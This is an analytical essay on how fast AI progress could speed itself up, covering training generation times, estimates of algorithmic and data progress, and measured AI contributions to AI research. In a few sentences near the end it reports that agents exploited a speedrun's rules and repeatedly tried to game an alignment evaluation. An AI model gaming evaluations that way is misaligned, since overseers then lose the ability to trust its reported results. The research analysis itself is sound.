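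The two estimates differ because in the first, developers gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over the research. In the spreadsheet, developers have had no time to shorten their runs. Training time therefore matters more when the automation of research is abrupt.

Both estimates probably understate the delay. They include only two steps, improving the software and retraining the model, and leave out safety testing and adoption. The spreadsheet also assumes developers can keep training their existing model, which is easier than starting over. And both estimates allow training time to fall towards zero, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* regards as highly unlikely. Even if training can become ten times faster, it may not become a thousand times faster.

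Developers could also avoid some training runs by training an existing model further on selected tasks or modifying parts of it. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report cites an analysis in which single improvements made after the main run often helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and occasionally about a hundredfold. But those gains were in particular domains, so a model that depends on them improves unevenly. It is also unclear how long developers can keep improving the same underlying model.

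The quickest workaround is to use the existing model better, which requires no training run. A developer can write better instructions for it, let it think for longer, or build better *scaffolding*, the software around a model that gives it tools and divides up its work. However, longer thinking uses more computation every time the model is used. Eth and Davidson describe a case where an AI needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, and the chips they run on could not run experiments at the same time.

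According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the loops in AI development take anywhere from seconds, for a better scaffold, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The fast loops may run out of improvements early. An agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably make some progress and then stall until someone improved the model inside it.

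### Release dates in 2025 and 2026

The gap between frontier releases has shortened a lot at the two leading companies. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 major releases by seven developers between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026 up to July. OpenAI's fell from 103 days to 52 and then 35. Google's gap widened in 2026, however, and Meta had released no frontier language model for fifteen months. The gap between releases by any of the seven developers shrank to 8 days, but much of that drop came from more companies entering the field.

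Models also keep the lead for less time than they used to. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after March 2023, and that no later model stayed there much longer than three months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

Much of the drop in the time between releases comes from companies dividing the same progress into smaller releases, so monthly releases don't mean that a generation takes a month. Segreto attributes part of the latest halving to developers who stopped saving their improvements for a yearly flagship model and began to ship intermediate versions, a switch they can make only once. The Decoder likewise notes that jumps between leading models now come faster but are smaller.

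Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. A company that kept up with that rate would gain about 2 points per release if it released models as often as Anthropic did in 2025, and about 1 point at Anthropic's 2026 pace. A 1-point gain is too small to measure reliably, since the 90 percent confidence interval for OpenAI's o1-mini spans 5 points. Version numbers are no better as a guide to generations. GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5 according to Epoch AI, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

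A lab can also release models more often without getting improvements to its researchers any sooner. Suppose South takes twelve months to turn an idea into a model that its staff use, and starts a new model every two months. It releases six models a year, but an idea from January doesn't help its researchers until the following January. If South starts a model every month instead, it will release twelve a year, but the idea will still take twelve months. Burtsev's limit depends on that twelve-month delay, not on the number of releases.

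Some of the delay has probably become shorter, because an improvement that needs only post-training can now reach researchers in an intermediate version, when it might once have waited for the next flagship. We can't tell from release dates how much of the progress came through intermediate versions, or how long the large training runs and the research before them now take.

Outside events also affect release dates. The technology analysis site Serious Insights reports that in June 2026 OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview after talks with the US government, and that federal security reviews complicated Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a review can delay a model's public release without delaying the company's own use of it.

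To measure the delay directly, we would need to know when a developer found an improvement, when it finished training a model that includes it, and when its researchers switched to that model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

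## How much of recent progress came from compute, data and algorithms

Short generations lead to a fast takeoff only if each model contributes much of the improvement in its successor. Suppose North's new model scores 15 points higher on the ECI than its last one. North also used more chips, bought better data, hired more researchers and used the old model for some of the work. The speed of takeoff depends on how many of those 15 points came from the old model's work.

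Economists use *growth accounting* to study why countries grow richer. They measure how much labour and capital have grown, estimate how much extra output that should have produced, and credit the rest to better technology. They call this remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency in the same way, as the part of AI progress that training compute doesn't explain.

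### Efficiency as a remainder

The accounts split the growth of effective compute into training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Outsiders can estimate training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, but they have to infer efficiency. On the ECI, ten times the compute adds about 15 points, so North's 15-point gain means its effective compute rose about tenfold. If North used three times as much training compute as before, its efficiency must have risen 3.3-fold. If outsiders got the compute wrong and North used five times as much as before, efficiency only doubled.

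The efficiency figure therefore includes any error in the compute estimate. It also includes every gain in scores that didn't come from a bigger training run, such as gains from a better network design, cleaner data, a new post-training method, or practice questions that resemble the benchmark. All of this is usually called "algorithmic progress", though much of it may have little to do with algorithms.

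Breakdowns of AI progress into compute, data and algorithms don't include the intelligence of existing models as an input, because capability is the output they explain. An existing model can only contribute by changing an input. If it finds a better training method or writes better training text, its contribution is counted as efficiency. If customers pay to use it and the developer spends the money on chips, its contribution is counted as compute. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) notes that to say how much of a gain in capability came from AI, we would also have to estimate how much came from human research and training compute. We could do this only after the new model existed, so the answer would always be somewhat out of date.

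### How fast efficiency has grown

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew almost threefold a year. This is the figure people quote most often. It comes from fitting a scaling law to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted standard collections of text. In this scaling law, the same model size and amount of data count for more each year.

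At that rate, training would have become 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023, while training compute grew about a millionfold. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute therefore supplied a little under 60 percent of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also divided up the reduction in prediction error, and attributed 60 to 95 percent of it to compute. Both estimates are now out of date, because they stop before reasoning models and leave out post-training.

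Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizons, which reflect post-training. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which means it grew about 3.3-fold a year. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which share a training method but differ in size. There, 1 percent more compute was associated with a horizon about 0.45 percent longer. At that rate, effective compute would have to grow almost 14-fold a year to explain the trend. If training compute grew about 4-fold a year, they estimate that efficiency grew about 3.5-fold. This estimate depends heavily on two families of models, and its confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

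In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, gives a much higher figure. Ho now guesses that efficiency grows about tenfold a year when post-training is included, but would not be surprised by anything from 2 to 50 times. The guess draws on several newer studies. One of them, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which the ECI is based on, estimated growth of 6, 10 or 20 times a year, depending on the method.

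Fitting a line through the models that reached each score with the least compute gives even higher estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used this method and estimated algorithmic progress at 16 to 60 times a year.

| Estimate | Period | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Prediction of text | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
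| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | METR time horizons | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
| Epoch AI | Recent years | Judgement from published studies | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each score | 16 to 60 | |

(The range for Ho and colleagues comes from a later recalculation with newer data. The original was narrower.)

Estimates based on the model that reaches a given level of ability with the least compute mostly measure catching up with existing models. Catching up can take little compute because of *distillation*, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with about 3 percent of the training compute. These estimates usually count only the small model's compute, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. But it doesn't help anybody build a model better than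 the teacher, which a takeoff requires.

The method can also fail outright. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho points out that a line through those two models would have efficiency growing fivefold every month, or about 240 million times a year.

The statistical studies have problems too. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, the lead author of the time-horizon paper, has argued that correcting this could cut the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

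Some of the agreement among lower estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay from February 2026, lists three estimates of between 3 and 4 times a year. They come from the eight-month halving time, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the falling price of open models. These are measures of quite different things, and there is no strong reason why they should match.

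I think we can conclude from this literature only that efficiency grew by a factor of a few each year up to 2023 and has probably grown faster since.

### Gains that depend on scale

If training methods became ten times as efficient every year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would have a training method about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds it hard to believe that the differences between the two models add up to a factor of a million, because both are transformers, the network design that nearly all language models have used since 2017.

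In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch to the transformer itself, gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured saving from all of them together was only 7.9 because their effects partly overlap. Including published estimates for improvements they didn't test still leaves the total below a factor of 100, far less than the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

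Much of the difference seems to come from two changes that save more compute in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. In the experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other was a correction to the scaling laws. Until 2022, the standard advice was to use most extra compute for larger models. Increasing the model and its data in equal proportion turned out to be better, and the old advice wasted more compute as training runs grew.

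Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 levels of compute and account for a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two changes whose effect depends on scale account for 88 percent of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

This makes the split between compute and efficiency much less clean. Imagine a developer that keeps using one transformer recipe and does nothing but buy chips. Compared with an LSTM trained on the same chips, its efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. Compared with last year's transformer, it doesn't grow at all. Nobody at this company has discovered anything, but a study that uses the LSTM as its baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress. Most of the other estimates rule this out by assumption. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, treats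 every improvement as saving the same proportion of compute at any scale. (Gains of this kind would also dry up if the supply of chips stopped growing, unless researchers found others.)

I wouldn't rely too heavily on the exact figures. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and Epoch AI calculates that the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the total a lot. Scale dependence also can't explain progress in a year when training runs hardly grew, and Ho thinks the year before February 2026 was like that.

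### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, instead attributes most of the progress to better data, which fits recent years better. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to text that closely matches what they want a model to do, and much of that text is now synthetic (written by other models). Alibaba's Qwen3 uses nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data.

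Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers as far as Millidge could tell. Some of that money paid doctors and PhDs to write questions with worked answers. Millidge calls the argument "just vibes" because it rests mainly on experience in the field. He proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

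In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han compared the effects of better data and better training recipes. They took one publicly known recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, better data accounted for about two thirds of the combined reduction.

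That is good evidence for Millidge's claim, but it comes with several problems:

- The largest training runs used about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4. Small models have little room for junk, so careful filtering probably helps them more than it would help a frontier model.
- The experiment gives recipes no credit for making large training runs possible. Patel and Han think this was their main contribution, since many of the tricks exist to stop big runs from breaking down.
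- The gains overlap. Changing data and recipe together saved 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent, but they base that on benchmark scores, not on compute saved.
- All the text came from people. The experiment included no synthetic data, which is central to Millidge's account of the last few years.

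Other evidence points to a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Ho measured the threefold annual gain up to 2023 by testing how well models predict ordinary text. Practice exam questions shouldn't help much with that, so they can't explain much of the older trend.

The two explanations probably apply to different periods. Scale-dependent changes fit the years up to 2023, when training runs grew enormously and progress was measured by prediction error. Data fits the years since, when benchmarks became the usual measure and developers began paying experts to write training data. Ho also thinks both matter but isn't sure the numbers add up. Millidge saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were starting to contribute more again, particularly through reinforcement learning.

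The speed of takeoff depends partly on who makes the better data. If most of it comes from hired doctors and mathematicians, much of what we call algorithmic progress is human labour, which a better model speeds up only if it can replace those experts. If models write, filter and test the data, each model can directly improve the data used to train its successor. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by trial and error.

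### Training compute since 2024

Training compute, the other factor in the accounts, used to be easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020.

Since 2024, however, few developers have published enough for outsiders to estimate their training compute, and what we know suggests slower growth. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. In mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of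 was still that of Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Had the record kept growing fivefold a year, it would have been about 2.5 × 10^27 by then. A developer may have done a run that large without disclosing it.

Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed as well. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, compared with about 6 in 2023. Developers can make training runs grow faster than that by using a larger share of their chips or training for longer, but only for a while.

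Meanwhile, capabilities improved faster. The frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models arrived, while models without reasoning gained 6. If compute grew more slowly while scores rose faster, efficiency gains must have sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, similarly attributes the faster growth of time horizons in 2024 and 2025 to companies discovering how to scale up reinforcement learning, which brought progress with few extra resources.

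Finding more efficient methods also takes compute, but estimates of efficiency gains count only the compute that trains the final model. If a company spends a billion dollars on experiments and finds a better method, these estimates count the improvement as a gain in efficiency. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final training run took less.

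### The shares in logarithms

Compute and efficiency multiply, so we divide progress between them using logarithms, which count every doubling equally, whichever factor it came from. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5. The natural logarithms of 4.5 and 3 are 1.50 and 1.10, which add up to 2.60, so efficiency accounts for 42 percent of the growth.

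Nobody has measured AI's own contribution, so the last column of the table is only an illustration. It assumes that AI caused a third of the efficiency gain, again in logarithms. In the threefold case, people would then have achieved a factor of 2.1 without AI, and AI would have supplied the remaining factor of 1.4.

| Efficiency gain per year | Estimate it comes from | Share of all progress | AI's share if it caused a third |
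|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 42% | 14% |
| 3.5 | Whitfill and colleagues | 45% | 15% |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 60% | 20% |

AI's share of progress depends more on how much of the efficiency gain AI caused than on how large the gain was. Assuming AI caused a third of the gain, its share rises only from 14 percent if efficiency triples each year to 20 percent if it grows tenfold. If AI caused two thirds of the gain, the shares would be 28 and 40 percent.

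An error in the estimated growth of training compute would also matter a lot, because it changes both factors. Suppose effective compute did grow 13.5-fold a year, but training compute only doubled. Efficiency must then have grown 6.75-fold, which raises its share of progress from 42 to 73 percent. We know little about training runs since 2024, so I would treat any share for the last two years as a rough guess.

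### Three meanings of "share"

When people say that AI is responsible for some percentage of AI progress, they may mean the share of the work that AI does, the share of progress that wouldn't have happened without it, or the share of growth that an accounting exercise assigns to an input. These shares can differ widely for the same company.

AI's contribution can truthfully be reported as a share of research work, of algorithmic progress or of all progress, and these shares can differ widely. In another invented example from North, its models do 50 percent of the hours of research work, so its researchers get twice as much done. But many of their experiments have to wait for chips, so research on algorithms goes only 25 percent faster. Without AI, that research would go at 80 percent of its present speed, so AI's share of algorithmic progress is 20 percent. If algorithms supply 42 percent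 of all progress, AI is responsible for about 8 percent of the total.

The share of North's progress that wouldn't have happened without AI also depends on what North would have done instead. Without models to help, it might have hired more programmers and lost less than 20 percent of its progress. Shares measured this way don't have to add up to 100 percent. North would make no progress without chips or without researchers, so each would account for all of it.

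Compute's share of progress in an accounting exercise can be far from its causal share, as Whitfill and colleagues' model shows. By their estimates, growth in training compute explains only about half of the growth in effective compute. But they assume that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute alone, so halving the growth of all research compute would also halve the growth of time horizons, and progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing. In a version where human researchers also matter, halving compute growth would still reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent.

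Some claims are about a share of the *speed-up* rather than total progress. Globaia reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Since the speed-up is half of the new pace, AI would account for about 40 percent of progress at that pace.

Whether AI progress is speeding itself up depends on how much more the next model adds, so even a correct figure for what AI adds now would not be enough to determine it. If North's successor model made algorithmic research 50 percent faster, compared with 25 percent for its current model, and the research got no harder in the meantime, North's efficiency gain would rise from 3 times a year to about 3.7.

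## What current models contribute to their successors

North's current model can help its successor by doing research work, which means writing code, running experiments, finding bugs, speeding up programs and suggesting what to try next. It can also produce training material, such as text to learn from, practice tasks with automatic tests, grades for other models' attempts, and worked answers to imitate.

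Research improvements, such as bug fixes and better training recipes, help a successor equally no matter who found them, but training material written by a model passes on some of that model's abilities and mistakes. Companies publish far more about AI's research work than about model-written training material, though mostly as counts of how much their staff use AI.

### How much OpenAI's agents do

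Until June 2026, the coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used over $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000.

Adding 3.1 agent-workdays to each human one would quadruple research effort only if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's. Evidence from Anthropic suggests it may not be. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. But even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army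 of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of the delays in agent sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

OpenAI also used a model to classify whether its agents succeeded in sessions where the outcome was clear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A one-line correction counts the same as a complete change of plan. These success rates therefore measure agents supervised by a researcher, unlike METR's time horizons, which measure agents working alone.

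In January the agents mostly wrote code for experiments and infrastructure. By August they did more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for getting technical support from other teams, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions.

High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote. This measure probably understates planning, since abandoning a project takes one sentence and carrying it out takes thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI also says that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up. It describes the current system as an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

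### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. The company uses "led" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The term comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each.

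| Level | Name | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do all of it |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, for example to look something up |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task, and a person corrects and approves it |
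| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic built its own list of tasks for the index. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned each one a level. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

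The share at level 4 was below 1 percent in February, according to IT之家, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) puts it at 1 percent in March. Either way it rose very fast, but Claude's contribution didn't necessarily grow 26-fold, because the figure counts only tasks that have reached level 4. If Claude was already doing large parts of many tasks at level 3, a modest improvement could move a lot of them to level 4 at about the same time. The figure also doesn't capture progress from level 2 to level 3.

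The 26 percent is also a share of the work, so it doesn't measure how much slower Anthropic's research would be without Claude. Claude did the grading, which could have biased the figure. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and notes that a list based on how people do research could entirely miss what matters if AI ends up doing research differently.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of whether its models could take over some of the decisions that researchers still make. The company reviewed sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would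 do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the person 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, its best model in April 2026, did so 64 percent of the time.

For this test, Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that Claude now makes better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers. In a footnote, Anthropic reports running the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won about 20 percent of the time. If every research decision belonged to one of these two groups, Mythos Preview would win more than half of all decisions only if more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions left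 room for improvement.

The test is more useful for comparing models, because they were all tested on the same 129 moments. With so few moments, though, chance could move each score by about 8 points in either direction.

A model can also be useful without being better than researchers on average. A researcher who is stuck can ask for a suggestion and ignore it if it looks wrong. The model's usefulness then depends on how good its ideas are when researchers go wrong, and on whether researchers can recognise the good ones.

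### A 52-fold speed-up and a 1.5 percent speed-up

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

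In its July 2026 study, METR found far smaller gains on a fairly similar task, the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error in the shortest time on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models the record-holding code from March 2026, access to 32 chips and up to $10,000 each to spend over five days.

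Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that look good by luck. METR therefore reran the winning versions many times. The reruns showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had not made training any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 had made it about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent.

The two results are compatible. Anthropic warns that the size of its speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In the NanoGPT contest, skilled people had already spent two years removing waste from the code. A frontier developer's training code is probably more like the contest code in this respect, so I think the NanoGPT result is the better guide to what an agent can add on its own. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that benchmarks may not reflect how far real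 AI research has been automated.

METR's main aim was to compare what the agents and people achieve per dollar. It defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which people would have achieved the same improvement. The agent is more cost-effective than people only below that budget. Interviews with two prolific contributors and a model's estimates of the effort behind each record suggested that a 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. On that basis, the horizons ranged from zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to $3,300 for Opus 4.8.

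These dollar figures are very uncertain. If a 1 percent improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The speed-up is small regardless of this cost.

An agent may be better value than a person for the first few thousand dollars, but running it again won't produce the same gain twice. METR models the search for improvements as apple picking. An agent quickly picks all the apples it can reach, so running it again doesn't help. People are slower but can reach higher apples.

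If this is right, a model's contribution to optimisation is closer to a one-time gain than to a steady series of improvements. Further gains require a more capable model.

A successor also has to be able to use what the agents find. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60 percent of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50 percent of that from GPT-5.5 was worth keeping. He described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. Some changes exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the error happened to touch the target. He did like GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips, which saved about 0.4 percent. The model found the problem by studying the timings in its own logs.

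The study may understate what agents contribute in practice. The agents worked without human help, in a setup that METR considers inefficient, and on code that already included some improvements made by AI. Both models now have successors.

METR also found that as contributors cut the training time from three minutes to a minute and a half, each further 1 percent improvement took about the same effort. Taken literally, this puts β close to zero over that range. β is the exponent in the research equation that measures how much harder research gets as efficiency rises, and a small β makes feedback much stronger for any given contribution from the models. METR doubts that β would stay this low over a wider range. The effort estimates are also weak, since they came from a model and often disagreed with what the contributors remembered.

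### Getting a discovery into the next model

Google has published one of the few cases where we can trace an AI's discovery into a frontier training run. Its AlphaEvolve system, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made an important routine in Gemini's training 23 percent faster and cut total training time by 1 percent.

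The second figure is so much smaller because the routine took up only about a twentieth of the run. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer gains 1 percent about every three days, so AlphaEvolve gave Google about three days' worth of ordinary progress. AlphaEvolve also improved job scheduling, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide, though most of that capacity does not train models. Google continues to benefit from both improvements, but each is a one-time gain.

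Gemini models made Gemini cheaper to train by a measured amount, which is a small-scale example of the full feedback loop in which models improve their successors. METR cautions that companies tend to report their successes, and that it is hard to compare such contributions with what people would have achieved without the models.

A discovery can also look impressive and contribute nothing. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from 0, if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100, if it did as well as it would have when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 in a week. The agents reached 97 after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. People chose the problem and the scoring, but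 the agents designed every experiment.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the effect of the winning method disappeared when Anthropic tried it on its production models. The agents had also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. In terms of Burtsev's model, the method was a large potential gain, none of which reached the successor. Anthropic acknowledges that the problem was unusually well suited to automation, so most alignment research would be even harder to automate.

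### Why imitation tends to stop at the teacher

The agents' problem, whether a student model can learn more than its teacher knows, was itself about training material. The simplest way to learn from another model is distillation, in which the student imitates the teacher's answers.

If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 10 percent of the time, a perfect imitator will too, because it copies the wrong answers as faithfully as the right ones. A student can sometimes do better if it is more knowledgeable and recognizes some of the teacher's errors, or if a developer removes bad answers before training. In both cases, the extra information comes from somewhere other than the teacher's answers.

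Search combined with a reliable check can provide such information. If the same teacher attempts a problem 20 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 88 percent. An automatic test can pick out the successes, and a model that trains on those will solve more than 10 percent of such problems at the first try. It can then search again from this higher level, on harder problems. (If it never succeeds, it has nothing to learn from.)

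The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go, where the rules provide a perfect check on who won. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared a network trained to imitate expert players with one that learned only by playing against itself. The self-taught network was worse at predicting experts' moves, but it beat the imitator within a day of training.

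Language models show a similar pattern in mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers raised a model's score on a difficult American school competition from about 16 percent to over 70. DeepSeek then trained a much smaller model to imitate the answers of its finished model, R1. The small model scored 72.6 percent, compared with R1's 79.8. When DeepSeek trained the small model with reinforcement learning instead, it scored only 47 percent.

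Imitation was by far the better choice for the small model, but the model remained less capable than its teacher, which had gained its ability through search. A developer that wants to surpass the best current models needs both methods. Imitation lets a successor start near the current model's level without repeating all the work, and search with checked answers can improve it beyond that level.

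Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem, and the base models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. On this evidence, the training mostly made models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. But in *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer on a wider range of tasks, and it could then solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

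If models improve mainly through longer and more varied practice, developers need a very large supply of tasks with reliable checks. Existing models can write many of these tasks and grade answers that no automatic test can check. When a model does the grading, the successor can improve only in ways that the grader can detect. The successor can still surpass the grader, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, but it may also learn to exploit the grader's errors, much as the agents exploited the speedrun's rules.

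### How much the training material helps

The best public measurements are of text that a model has rewritten. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over a thousand models on different mixtures of ordinary web text and text written by other models (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text did not give this speedup.

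If efficiency triples each year, developers would need between a year and a half and two years to achieve a gain of 5 to 10 times. But Kang and colleagues also found that models with more than about 8 billion weights, a small size by current standards, did not necessarily write better training text.

That second finding matters more for the speed of takeoff. Suppose North uses its current model to rephrase web pages, and this makes training the successor five times as efficient. If the successor then takes over the rephrasing but its text is no better than the old model's, North keeps the fivefold gain in efficiency but gets no further gain. A model can therefore contribute a great deal to its successor without adding to the feedback strength, which depends on whether a better model contributes more.

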